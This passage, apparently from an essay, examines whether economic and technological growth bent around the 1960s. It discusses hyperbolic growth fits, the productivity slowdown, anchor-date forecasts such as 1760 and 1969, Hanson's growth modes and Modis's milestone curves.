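The slowdown survives this objection, because on any hyperbola, whatever its end date, the doubling time must keep getting shorter. Doubling times have instead lengthened. On the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, world output grew by about 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, fast enough to double in under 15 years. In Roodman's figures, it took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. But the graph can't show that the change came in 1960 rather than 1970 or 1980.

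The year also depends on which economy one looks at. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though growth in world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years. Alexander himself says Britain had left the trend by about 1900. The acceleration had therefore ended at the frontier of technology long before the 1960s. World output kept accelerating for longer, probably because birth rates fell later elsewhere and poorer countries were catching up, neither of which is a change in the pace of invention.

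Roodman tested more formally when growth left the path. He fitted his model of gross world product only to the data before a given year, simulated thousands of possible continuations, and found the percentile at which the actual figure for that year fell. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 all came out above the 90th percentile because growth in the 19th century was faster than the model predicted. The four data points since 1990 all came out low because recent growth has been slower than predicted. As with von Foerster's head count, the shortfall becomes clear only about 30 years after the supposed turn.

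Roodman doesn't know whether the slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause". Earlier slowdowns in the record ended in a burst of innovation.

His work also supports Alexander's fifth step, up to a point. In a simple example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth speeds up because higher output allows more investment in every input, including technology.

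Standard growth models avoid the explosion by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates that output can't influence. This describes labour fairly well since the demographic transition, because people no longer have more children as their countries get richer. With AI systems that can do research, output could buy more labour. Whether this would restart the acceleration depends on how good those systems are and how much other constraints slow research, and dating a turning point to the 1960s doesn't help answer either question.

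### Was there a hyperbola to leave?

Alexander's story assumes that growth had long tended to accelerate until something interrupted it. Ben Garfinkel doubts that growth had this tendency. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examined the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. AI Impacts sees a similar pattern in another set of historical estimates in *Historical economic growth trends*.

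Garfinkel's main complaint is that much of the older data is guesswork. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also ran a regression on the population estimates up to 1700 and found a plausible range of about −0.2 to 0.5 for the exponent, where 0 means exponential growth and 1 means a growth rate proportional to population size. He concludes growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition explains this at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years.

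In reply, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy. A calculation of his shows that an error of about a factor of two in one ancient population estimate is enough to decide whether growth must have sped up. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, that slower rate gives a hundredfold rise over the earlier 10,000 years, which is quite believable without any acceleration.

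Christiano nevertheless thinks continuous acceleration is the better default. The main alternative, a series of separate exponential eras, needs more parameters to fit the same data and fits the period after 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that he wouldn't expect growth during the centuries of a transition to be neatly exponential anyway. He finds it easy to believe that foraging, farming and industrial societies grew for different reasons.

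Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, when he should have tested whether it is above zero. Roodman is right that any positive B mathematically leads to a singularity. But Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 includes zero, so the older data don't establish that B was positive. Roodman's own estimate for gross world product, about 0.55, comes from a fit that includes the industrial era, when everyone agrees that growth accelerated.

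Roodman also objected that nobody can judge a rival curve's fit without specifying the size and pattern of errors it allows, which his model does and Garfinkel's comparison doesn't. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* takes a middle position and calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. That seems about right for the whole record, though the fit before 1500 is weaker than "ambiguous" suggests.

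This dispute is about what the slowdown interrupted, not whether it happened, which modern and fairly reliable figures show. If Christiano is right, acceleration is normal and might resume once the obstacle is gone. If Garfinkel is right, the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate once, that rise ended in the 1960s, and growth was not heading for a singularity. AI would then have to bring about a new transition. Even this view does not necessarily support scepticism about a future acceleration, since Robin Hanson, who sees history as a few separate growth modes, expects the next one to be much faster than the last.

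### Productivity

Growth in population and total output can slow because families get smaller. Productivity is closer to what people usually mean by technology, and several writers argue that its growth slowed too. Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the United States had used up its low-hanging fruit, including free land, many bright people without schooling, and the big inventions of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) makes the fullest historical case. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern chemistry transformed daily life between 1870 and 1970, and Gordon thinks nothing since has matched them.

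Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, came round to a similar view in 2021 by reviewing the main areas one at a time. Earlier generations saw revolutions in manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, medicine and communication. He finds only one revolution on that scale since about 1970, in computing.

US output per hour grew by 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970, and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014, according to Gordon's figures. Growth after 1970 was about as fast as before 1920, so the unusual period is the fast one from 1920 to 1970. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s as businesses adopted computers and the internet. In 2000, this could reasonably have been taken for a lasting upturn, but growth slowed again around the mid-2000s.

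Economists usually date the slowdown to 1973. John Fernald's statistical tests (2007), for example, put a break in US productivity growth in the second quarter of that year. That date is misleadingly precise. Under a standard formula from the econometrician Jushan Bai, the date of a break is less certain when the break is small compared with the ordinary ups and downs of the series. For a fall in growth of 1.2 percentage points and yearly swings of around 1.5 points, the 95% range is about 17 years either side, so the break could have come in the early 1960s or the late 1980s. The oil crisis is a natural reason to pick 1973, but it comes from outside the productivity data.

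The slowdown came even though the world was putting far more effort into research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any rise in productivity growth, and that it has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

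This counts against the second step of Alexander's argument. The supply of researchers didn't stall when population growth did, because a larger share of people went into research. Growth slowed anyway, so falling birth rates can't be the whole explanation. The fifth step also becomes harder to achieve. If the past pattern holds, AI would have to make the number of researchers double in less than 13 years for growth to speed up at all. That may not be hard, since AI can be copied, but merely restoring the old supply of researchers wouldn't be enough.

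Philippon's "Additive Growth" casts doubt on whether there was a turn. It finds that the yearly increase in productivity last changed size around 1930, not 1973. When productivity rises by the same amount each year, its percentage growth rate falls gradually for decades, and a test that looks for a sudden break in that rate will tend to report a date somewhere in the middle of the decline.

Gordon's own numbers support the same conclusion when expressed as levels. If US output per hour was 100 in 1920, it was about 402 in 1970 and 815 in 2014, an average gain of 6 points a year in the golden age and 9 in the stagnation. People who say progress has slowed and people who say it hasn't can both be right, because the percentage growth rate fell while the yearly gain in points rose. I don't think additive growth fully answers the stagnation case, though. Even if a constant yearly gain is the right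 comparison, Bloom and colleagues' figures mean that achieving it now takes 23 times the research effort, which is hard to call healthy.

### The direction of the turn

Where these series turn, growth slows. People who hope to date an inflection are looking for the opposite, a change from slowing to acceleration, so a downward turn can't be that inflection on any scale. At most, it can mark the start of the slow period that a later upward turn would end.

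A slowdown may not produce a lasting concave stretch. World population has had one, on a log scale since the 1960s and in levels since 1990. But suppose US productivity growth simply dropped from 2.8% to 1.6% in the early 1970s and stayed there. The log graph would be two straight lines meeting at a kink. In levels, the yearly gain would fall from about 11 points to 6.5 and immediately start rising again, passing its old peak in about 2004. The level would be convex both before and after the kink, so growth could become convex again without anything very dramatic happening.

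A switch that mattered would be a lasting rise in the percentage growth rate, and its date would be when that rate stopped falling. No such date is in sight for population, since the UN projects that its growth will fall to 0.5% a year by 2046 and that the total will be shrinking by 2084. For output, Alexander's argument implies that the date would come when AI systems can do enough of the world's research. That depends on the AI systems rather than on how long ago the birth rate fell.

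## Can the Industrial Revolution and the Moon landing serve as anchor dates?

The Moon landing of July 1969 is the best-remembered event near the turn of the 1960s, and the Industrial Revolution is the usual starting point for modern progress. The pair make tempting anchor dates, historical dates that fix points on a curve. No published work seems to set out the whole argument, so this is a reconstruction:

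1. Technology follows a single symmetrical S-curve.
2. The curve began to rise with the Industrial Revolution, in about 1760.
3. It turned in 1969, since people have done nothing as ambitious as Apollo in the decades after it.
4. On a symmetrical curve, the end is as far after the turn as the start is before it.
5. The turn came 209 years after the start, so the end comes 209 years after the turn, in 2178.

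The 1760 starting date is only a convention. The table gives results for other starting dates and for a Gompertz curve, which takes longer to level off.

| Start | Reason for choosing it | End, symmetrical curve | End, Gompertz curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | English productivity begins to rise | 2338 | about 2960 |
| 1700 | Yakovenko's faster hyperbola begins | 2238 | about 2690 |
| 1760 | Conventional date | 2178 | about 2530 |
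| 1830 | First railway between major cities | 2108 | about 2340 |

The starts and ends are again the years in which technology reaches 10% and 90% of its ceiling. On a logistic curve, the level of technology then rises fivefold from the start to the turn, but few people would describe the progress from 1760 to 1969 as fivefold. If it was fiftyfold, then 1760 was the 1% point, and the curve reaches 90% in about 2069, more than a century earlier than with a fivefold rise. The forecaster therefore needs a measure of technology as well as the two dates.

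The argument also leaves open what happens in 2178. On a logistic curve, progress has nearly stopped by then. On a tangent curve, which is just as symmetrical but turns upward, progress becomes infinite. The tangent curve fits only if the yearly gain shrank from 1760 until 1969, but it grew, so the logistic curve remains, and it forecasts stagnation.

### When did growth begin in England?

Britain industrialised first, so dating the Industrial Revolution depends mostly on English evidence. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated English productivity for each decade from 1250 to 1860. Nobody recorded total output in medieval England, so they worked from surviving records of wages, which are good, and of population, which are less so.

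Their method relies on the fixed amount of land. When the population grew, each worker had less land to work with, and wages fell. As long as technology stood still, wages and population therefore moved up and down along one curve. If wages were higher than the curve allowed for a given population, productivity must have risen. In logarithms, the relationship is

w = φ + a − αl,

where w is the real wage, l is the population, a is productivity and φ is a constant. The number α measures how strongly crowding pushed wages down. To estimate it they used the Black Death of 1348, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives α = 0.70, so a 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%. With α known, each decade's wages and population give its productivity.

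England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. When the population recovered, wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had made no lasting gain in more than three centuries. During the 17th century, wages began to rise above the level that had previously gone with a population of that size.

Bouscasse and colleagues date the change by letting the growth rate shift once at an unknown time between 1550 and 1800. The most likely decade is the 1600s, but they estimate only a 59% chance that the break came before 1640 and a 73% chance that it came before 1680. They write "1600" for simplicity. Under the symmetrical rule, moving the start from 1600 to 1680 would move the end from 2338 to 2258.

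Growth after the break was slow. In the full model, productivity rose by about 2% per decade until 1800 and by 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Doubling takes 350 years at the first rate and about 140 at the second. A simpler version of the model gives 4% and then 19%, which looks much more like a revolution. The estimates differ because the two versions treat land differently. Steam power let people get energy from coal instead of from woods and pasture, so land became less important and population growth lowered wages less. The full model counts this as a change in the structure of the economy, while the simpler one counts it as productivity growth.

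The date of the later acceleration is less certain than that of the first. A draft abstract in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) dates it to 1810. The 2023 draft by Bouscasse and colleagues moves it to 1770, and the published paper returns to 1810. All three versions date the start of growth to 1600. In the simple model, the economists set the 1810 break in advance because of the Industrial Revolution and estimated only the earlier one. Anyone who uses 1810 as an anchor is therefore relying on existing histories of the Industrial Revolution, without independent support from the wage data.

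Other scholars have proposed widely different dates for the start of growth. The traditional date is around 1800. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution, which meant that Britain must already have been fairly rich by 1750 and so had grown earlier. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in income per person from 1270 onward. Gregory Clark's productivity series is no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th, but Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity rose 95% between 1500 and 1850. Their series is easier to believe, since Clark himself called some swings in his own series "inexplicable" unless they are measurement errors. But the Bouscasse series assumes that employers paid workers roughly what they added to output, which is a strong assumption for the Middle Ages.

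Writing for Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford doubts that progress had a beginning and calls the Industrial Revolution a more intense phase of something much older. The factories needed workers, and better farming had freed people from the land at least a century earlier. Foreign trade, which depended on earlier improvements in ships, had been drawing people from farms to London since the mid-1500s. Even stone tools improved. Some of the oldest techniques produced about 10 millimetres of cutting edge per gram of stone, while some of the most advanced produced 25.

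His best example is the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636. Inventors began serious work on it in the 1700s, but their early machines bruised the grain or broke down. Working machines existed by the late 1700s, but one account from 1800 credits one workman, Stevenson, with almost all of those in England. Farmers adopted them widely only in the mid-1800s, when machine shops could build them accurately and railways could deliver them. A historian could date this one invention to 1636, 1790 or 1850, and the Industrial Revolution consists of thousands like it.

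Crawford also cites a calculation by the economist Paul Romer, which shows that growth must have sped up at some point. If income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had always grown by 2% a year, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000. The calculation rules out constant growth at the modern rate but can't date the change. If growth accelerated gradually, the start is the year it passed some threshold, and a forecaster can move the end of the curve by choosing a different threshold.

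### What does the Moon landing measure?

Apollo was an achievement in moving people fast and far, so it is a poor measure of progress in medicine, farming or computing. Even for speed of travel, 1969 is in the wrong place on the curve to serve as an anchor.

The inflection point of an S-curve is where the yearly gain is largest. The record for the fastest human travel made its largest gain in April 1961, when Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 27,400 km/h, five weeks after the X-15 rocket plane had reached about 4,700 km/h. Apollo 10 raised the record to 39,897 km/h in May 1969, and it stood for more than half a century. So 1969 was close to the top of this curve, but it serves as the midpoint in the argument.

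The symmetrical rule fails on the speed record. If Apollo 10's speed is the ceiling, the X-15 passed 10% of it in March 1961 and Gagarin passed 50% in April. The rule would then put the 90% point in May 1961, but astronauts didn't reach it until December 1968, on Apollo 8.

Other speed records have other dates, and each gives its own end when combined with a start in 1760.

| Candidate for the turn | Year | End, symmetrical curve |
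|---|---|---|
| First test of an intercontinental missile | 1957 | 2154 |
| Gagarin's orbit | 1961 | 2162 |
| Moon landing | 1969 | 2178 |
| Last airspeed record for a jet aircraft | 1976 | 2192 |

The SR-71, an American spy plane, holds the jet speed record at about 3,500 km/h. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the history of airspeed as three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits, then replaced it. The last generation reached its limit near the current record, but nobody had enough reason to pay for another. This history is a chain of S-curves, and its turns show when each type of engine reached its limits.

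The need to carry fuel also limits a rocket's speed. The speed a rocket can gain is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its full weight to its empty weight, so doubling the speed means squaring that ratio. If a rocket weighs nine times as much full as empty, going twice as fast with the same kind of fuel would require it to weigh 81 times as much full as empty.

Speed records depend on where people send vehicles as well as on how good the engines are. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends and found one in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile cut the time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must reach a certain speed to cross an ocean, so the first one able to do so broke the speed record by a huge margin. The same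 reasoning applies to Apollo. Earth's gravity accelerates a capsule falling back from the Moon to nearly 40,000 km/h, however good its engines are. The record stopped rising because people stopped going anywhere that required more speed.

Governments decided how far people went into space. NASA's share of US federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, three years before the landing, and fell to about 1% by 1975. Grace gives an older example of a record that depended on what someone was willing to pay for. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record she knows of was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and had a small payload, and the army seems to have wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suspects that the altitude record reflected changing demand for such projects more than changing technology.

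Long pauses after a giant project are also common. Egyptian builders raised the record for the tallest structure from about 13 metres to 146.5 in roughly a century, and the record stood until Lincoln Cathedral broke it in 1311, nearly 4,000 years later. An observer who used the Great Pyramid as an anchor date would have learned more about the pharaohs' priorities than about the future of engineering. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Warship sizes were then on a roughly hyperbolic path that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for 40 years.

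The best evidence of a broader turn in technological progress around the time of Apollo is energy use. *If declining population growth is a cause of stagnation* describes what the writer J. Storrs Hall calls the Henry Adams curve, on which energy use per person grew exponentially for about two centuries and went flat around 1970. Energy use reflects far more of the economy than rocketry does. But it leaves out efficiency, as ITIF's example of the train passenger showed, and the oil crises of the 1970s gave everyone a reason to use less energy. Together with the productivity slowdown, the curve makes a turn around 1970 plausible for heavy industry and transport, though the Moon landing only provides a memorable date for it, not further evidence.

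The price of reaching orbit, meanwhile, has fallen since the Shuttle era. The Space Shuttle cost more per kilogram than the Apollo rockets it replaced. In 2018 Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, put the Shuttle's cost at about $54,500 per kilogram and the advertised price of SpaceX's Falcon 9 at $2,720, a twentieth as much. Measured in kilograms per dollar, spaceflight reached its low point in the Shuttle era and began improving around 2010. If 2010 is the midpoint, a start in 1760 gives an end in 2260, and a start in 1957, when the space age began, gives 2063. Cheaper launches are progress, and they weaken the claim that the space frontier closed in 1969. But most of the extra capacity has gone into satellites, which need only orbital speed, so it hasn't raised the speed record.

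### Speed curves from before Apollo

Several writers drew curves of human speed while it was still rising quickly. In May 1961 the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine published "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", which extended various trends into the future. In a mailing-list post titled *STINE*, the novelist Damien Broderick quotes its most famous forecast, that crewed vehicles would "achieve near-infinite speeds by 1982", which Stine said might happen sooner. Gregory Sullivan's *PREDICTION* (1996) quotes another, that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

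Stine was right about the next few years. Gagarin's flight multiplied the speed record almost sixfold at about the time the article came out. A simple hyperbola that passes through the X-15's speed in March 1961 and reaches infinity in 1982 gives 7,700 km/h for May 1969, when Apollo 10 flew five times as fast. A reader who checked the curve that year would have thought it too low, although the record was about to stop rising. As with von Foerster's population formula, years of results that matched or exceeded the forecast did not show that it would fail.

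Hal Finney, a programmer, made a similar point in an exchange that Sullivan took up in 1997. Extending the speed and altitude records from about 1970 would have put people at Jupiter by 2000. When Broderick asked Stine in the 1990s about his old forecasts, Stine didn't retract them but replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

Some forecasters did better by thinking about limits. In 1952 the novelist Robert Heinlein also drew a steepening curve of human achievement, but he listed things people would not achieve by 2000, including time travel and faster-than-light travel. Black Gate, a fantasy magazine, judges that list almost entirely correct. Stine's curve would have had to pass the speed of light on its way to infinity. The biophysicist John Platt argued in "The Step to Man" (1965) that many of the century's rising curves were S-curves that would soon level off. His argument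 was strong for communication, because radio signals already travel at the speed of light. That reason doesn't apply to technologies that were still far from any physical limit, and computing power has grown enormously since he wrote.

### Henry Adams and the rule of phase

Long before Apollo, the American historian Henry Adams used anchor dates to forecast the end of progress in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, an essay dated 1 January 1909. Chemists knew that a substance changes phase abruptly, as when water turns to steam. Adams proposed that human thought does the same, and that each phase moves at the square of the speed of the one before. Each phase should therefore last the square root of the previous one's length.

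Henry Adams dated the start of the Mechanical Phase to 1600, the age of Galileo and Bacon, and its end to 1900, after the dynamo and the discovery of radium. He assumed that each phase lasts the square root of the length of the one before it, so the 300-year Mechanical Phase would be followed by an Electric Phase of about 17 years, ending in 1917. An Ethereal Phase would take another four years or so, and in 1921 thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities". He squared 300 to get 90,000 years for the Religious Phase before 1600.

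Adams noted that historians could place the change of thought that began the Mechanical Phase anywhere within a period of 200 years or more, but this choice hardly affects his result. Starting the phase in 1500 makes it 400 years long and moves the final date only from 1921 to 1924. The result depends almost entirely on when the phase ended. Adams tried moving the end from 1900 to 2000 and got about 2025. He also wrote that a physicist might date the end to about 1870. He didn't work that case through, but it gives about 1890, almost 20 years before he wrote the essay.

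A worse problem is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The table applies his rule to the same 300 years, starting from 1900 each time.

| Unit | Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 3,600 | 60 | 7.7 | 1905 |
| Years | 300 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 1921 |
| Decades | 30 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 1978 |
| Centuries | 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2205 |

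A law of history cannot depend on whether the historian counts in years or decades, so Adams's forecast had no content even before 1921 and 2025 passed without thought reaching its limit. He also named the last phase after the ether, which physicists were giving up at about the time he wrote.

Like the argument from 1760 and 1969, the rule of phase left open what the end would be. Adams believed that thought might settle into "an indefinitely long stationary period", or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change from worm to butterfly. He also compared history to a comet swinging around the sun, which would mean that humanity had already passed its point of greatest speed. He rejected the comparison because a comet speeds up far too slowly to match the growth of society's power, which he estimated had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900.

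François Meyer, a French scholar, made a more orderly attempt in 1947. Roodman lists the four upswings in human development that Meyer used: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is roughly 2.5 times shorter than the last. If the gaps kept shrinking at that rate, the upswings would converge in the 2190s. But if the last upswing began 150 years earlier, in 1600, as the English wage data suggest, they would converge more than 300 years earlier, in the 1870s.

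### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson used the farming and industrial transitions as anchors for his growth modes. He fitted the modes to estimates of world output over the last two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised in 2000. To combine an old mode x with a new mode y, he used the formula

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When a = 1, the two add. The switch is sharper when a is larger and very gradual when a is near zero. He found that a was 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry.

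| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest part | Doublings of output in the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 |

The 2020 date for industry is startling because it puts the midpoint of the Industrial Revolution half a century after Apollo. Hanson also tried adding four modes together, which fits the same data almost as well. In that version, a mode with a 58-year doubling time takes over in 1730 and one with a 15-year doubling time takes over in 1903. The same data set therefore supports 1730, 1903 or 2020, depending on how the modes combine.

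Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that output doubles a similar number of times in each one. If industry lasts as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he revised the paper. Adding the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, with 16 doublings, gave a later date, 2072. Counting the doublings in another way gave 2067, 2075 and 2120, and the four-mode version gave dates from 1963 to 2162. He was much more definite about the next mode's speed. Each mode had been over a hundred times faster than the last, so the next should double output every week or two.

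His other forecasts from the time vary as much. In June 1998 he wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that a faster mode might come within about 50 years. In the same month *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, which looks at the supply of investment, put the change about 150 years away. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he counted nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. He wrote that a transition seemed "already overdue", or due by around 2075 if brain growth is the better guide. He thought machines with human-level intelligence were the most likely cause.

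Hanson tested the method on the past. Using only data up to 1900, the four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the 20th century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he prefers, predicted only a 22-fold increase because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the new mode's doubling time was almost exactly right, and Hanson concluded that timing is the less reliable part of such forecasts.

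The years since 2000 allow another test. In the three-mode version, growth at the midpoint of a transition is the average of the two modes' rates. Farming's rate is almost zero and industry's is 11% a year, so output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year around 2020, doubling every 12.5 years. The latest doubling took 19 years. The model predicted that growth would speed up towards the full industrial rate, but it hasn't.

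Roodman objects that the model, taken literally, implies that the growth processes behind farming and industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, too small to notice. Hanson prefers to say that a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size. That is more believable, but it doesn't explain why reaching that size should take a similar number of doublings each time, and the dates depend on that. With only two completed modes of economic growth, the similarity between 8.9 and 7.6 doublings could easily be chance.

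He has proposed checking the model against prehistory. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that the model requires a gradual build-up to farming from about 100,000 years ago, and that newer archaeological finds fit this better than a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago. Many other models also allow a gradual transition. One reader objected that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because most people who read it will die before anyone can check it.

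Hanson has since made a forecast that points the other way. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a later post on the same blog, gives the world economy's doubling time since 1980 as 24 years. He expects population to peak in about 30 years and then shrink, with innovation slowing to a halt for centuries. If the economy doubles every D years until the peak and then halves every H years, all the innovation after the peak amounts to

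D·log₂(1 + H/D)

years' worth at the old pace. With D at 24 and H at 60, that is 43 years, or 73 including the 30 before the peak. Hanson makes an exception for cheap human-level AI, which could take the place of the missing people if it arrives in time. That forecast rests on birth rates and the pace of AI research, and the dates of the farming and industrial revolutions play no part in it.

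## Do lists of milestones show where the curve bends?

A forecast that depends on one or two anchor dates can shift by a century if one of those dates changes. A long list should be less sensitive to any single date, so several researchers have listed the major events from the Big Bang or the origin of life up to the internet and measured the gaps between them. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. If they keep shrinking by the same proportion, they add up to a finite total, which gives a date for the singularity. If they start to lengthen, the pace of change has peaked and turned downward.

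### Modis's milestones

In the best-known attempt, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist Theodore Modis collected 302 dates from 13 lists, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a museum timeline and a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. The dates fell into clusters, and Modis treated each cluster as one "canonical" milestone. His 28 milestones run from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

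He wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added to the world, but complexity has no agreed unit. He therefore defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is then

ΔC = I/ΔT,

where ΔT is the number of years to the next milestone and I is the same constant for all of them. With I set to 1, the most recent milestones come out as follows.

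| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press, scientific method | 1461 | 316 | 0.003 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1777 | 123 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1900 | 50 | 0.020 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1950 | 45 | 0.022 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

"Complexity" here is just the gap turned upside down, so it contains no information beyond the dates.

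Modis fitted two curves to these values, with the number of the milestone on the horizontal axis instead of the year. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds 2.1 times as much as the one before. The other curve, the bell-shaped slope of a logistic curve, peaks at milestone 27.9, or about 1990. He gave the logistic fit a confidence level of 70% and the exponential 30%. Each percentage is the chance of seeing at least as much scatter if that curve is right, so 30% is no reason to reject the exponential. Modis warned that the percentages leave out several sources of error.

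In a later update, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022), he wrote that the two curves describe the data "comparably well", except at the last point. The exponential curve predicts a gap of 29 years after 1950, but the gap in his list is 45 years. If he had ended the list with the personal computer, in about 1979, he would have had little reason to prefer the logistic curve. He also had the least outside support for the recent dates. He had added a list of his own partly because the other authors neglected the 20th century.

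The curves gave very different forecasts for the milestones after 1995.

| Milestone | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The 2002 paper gave 2038 and 2083 for the first two logistic dates, because Modis counted from 2000 instead of 1995. He also applied the symmetry rule to the whole curve and concluded that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years left, since the Big Bang was some 15 billion years before the inflection point.

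In the 2022 update, Modis reported that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential had appeared. Three years later, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. That was 14 years after the first date the exponential predicted and ten years before the first date the logistic predicted. Modis considers the new results largely compatible with the old ones, but his original logistic curve rules out a milestone in 2023, because even at its peak it puts milestones at least about 38 years apart, and 2023 is only 28 years after 1995.

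He then fitted a new curve to 14 milestones from human history, starting with the control of fire. Its peak falls between the internet and AI. The method that had earlier given 1990 puts this peak at about 2015, so the estimate moved 25 years later over 23 years of research. The next milestone on the new curve falls in 2050–2052. AI's place on the curve is also unsettled, because *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (Modis, 2023) forecast that AI would add somewhat less complexity than the internet, whereas the 2025 paper forecasts slightly more.

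The latest version, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), mentions that the gaps have recently been shrinking more slowly. The last five gaps in its list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The shrinking paused once and then resumed, and no gap in the list is longer than the one before it. The decline that Modis forecasts therefore lies entirely in the future part of the curve.

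Modis bases his expectation of a decline on physics. When cream is poured into coffee, the cup is easy to describe at first, with the cream on top, and at the end, when everything has mixed. It is most complex in between, while the cream is swirling. Modis argues that entropy follows an S-curve and that complexity behaves like the slope of that curve, so complexity must rise and then fall. He concedes that this relationship doesn't hold rigorously in all cases. Even if it holds for human society, the argument can't date the peak, because it gives no way to measure how far along the S-curve civilisation is.

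### The same milestones as a singularity

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used Modis's milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to argue instead that the acceleration would continue to a singularity in about 2045. He called the pattern exponential, though an exponential curve does not reach a singularity at any date.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that a hyperbola fits much better. He divided 1 by each gap to get the number of milestones per year, then looked for the singularity date that gave the closest fit. For the list that Kurzweil took from Modis, the result was

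milestones per year = 2.05/(2029 − t).

He did the same with a list of "biospheric revolutions" by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, which runs from the origin of life to the information age. The best-fitting date was 2027, and the constant in the formula was 1.89 instead of 2.05. Both formulas account for more than 99.8% of the variation in the data.

Korotayev reads the singularity dates of 2027 and 2029 as signs of a downward turn rather than an explosion, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. World population followed a similar hyperbola but left it in the early 1970s, half a century before its own singularity date, and he expects milestones to do the same. His interpretation relies on this comparison because a hyperbola has no inflection point.

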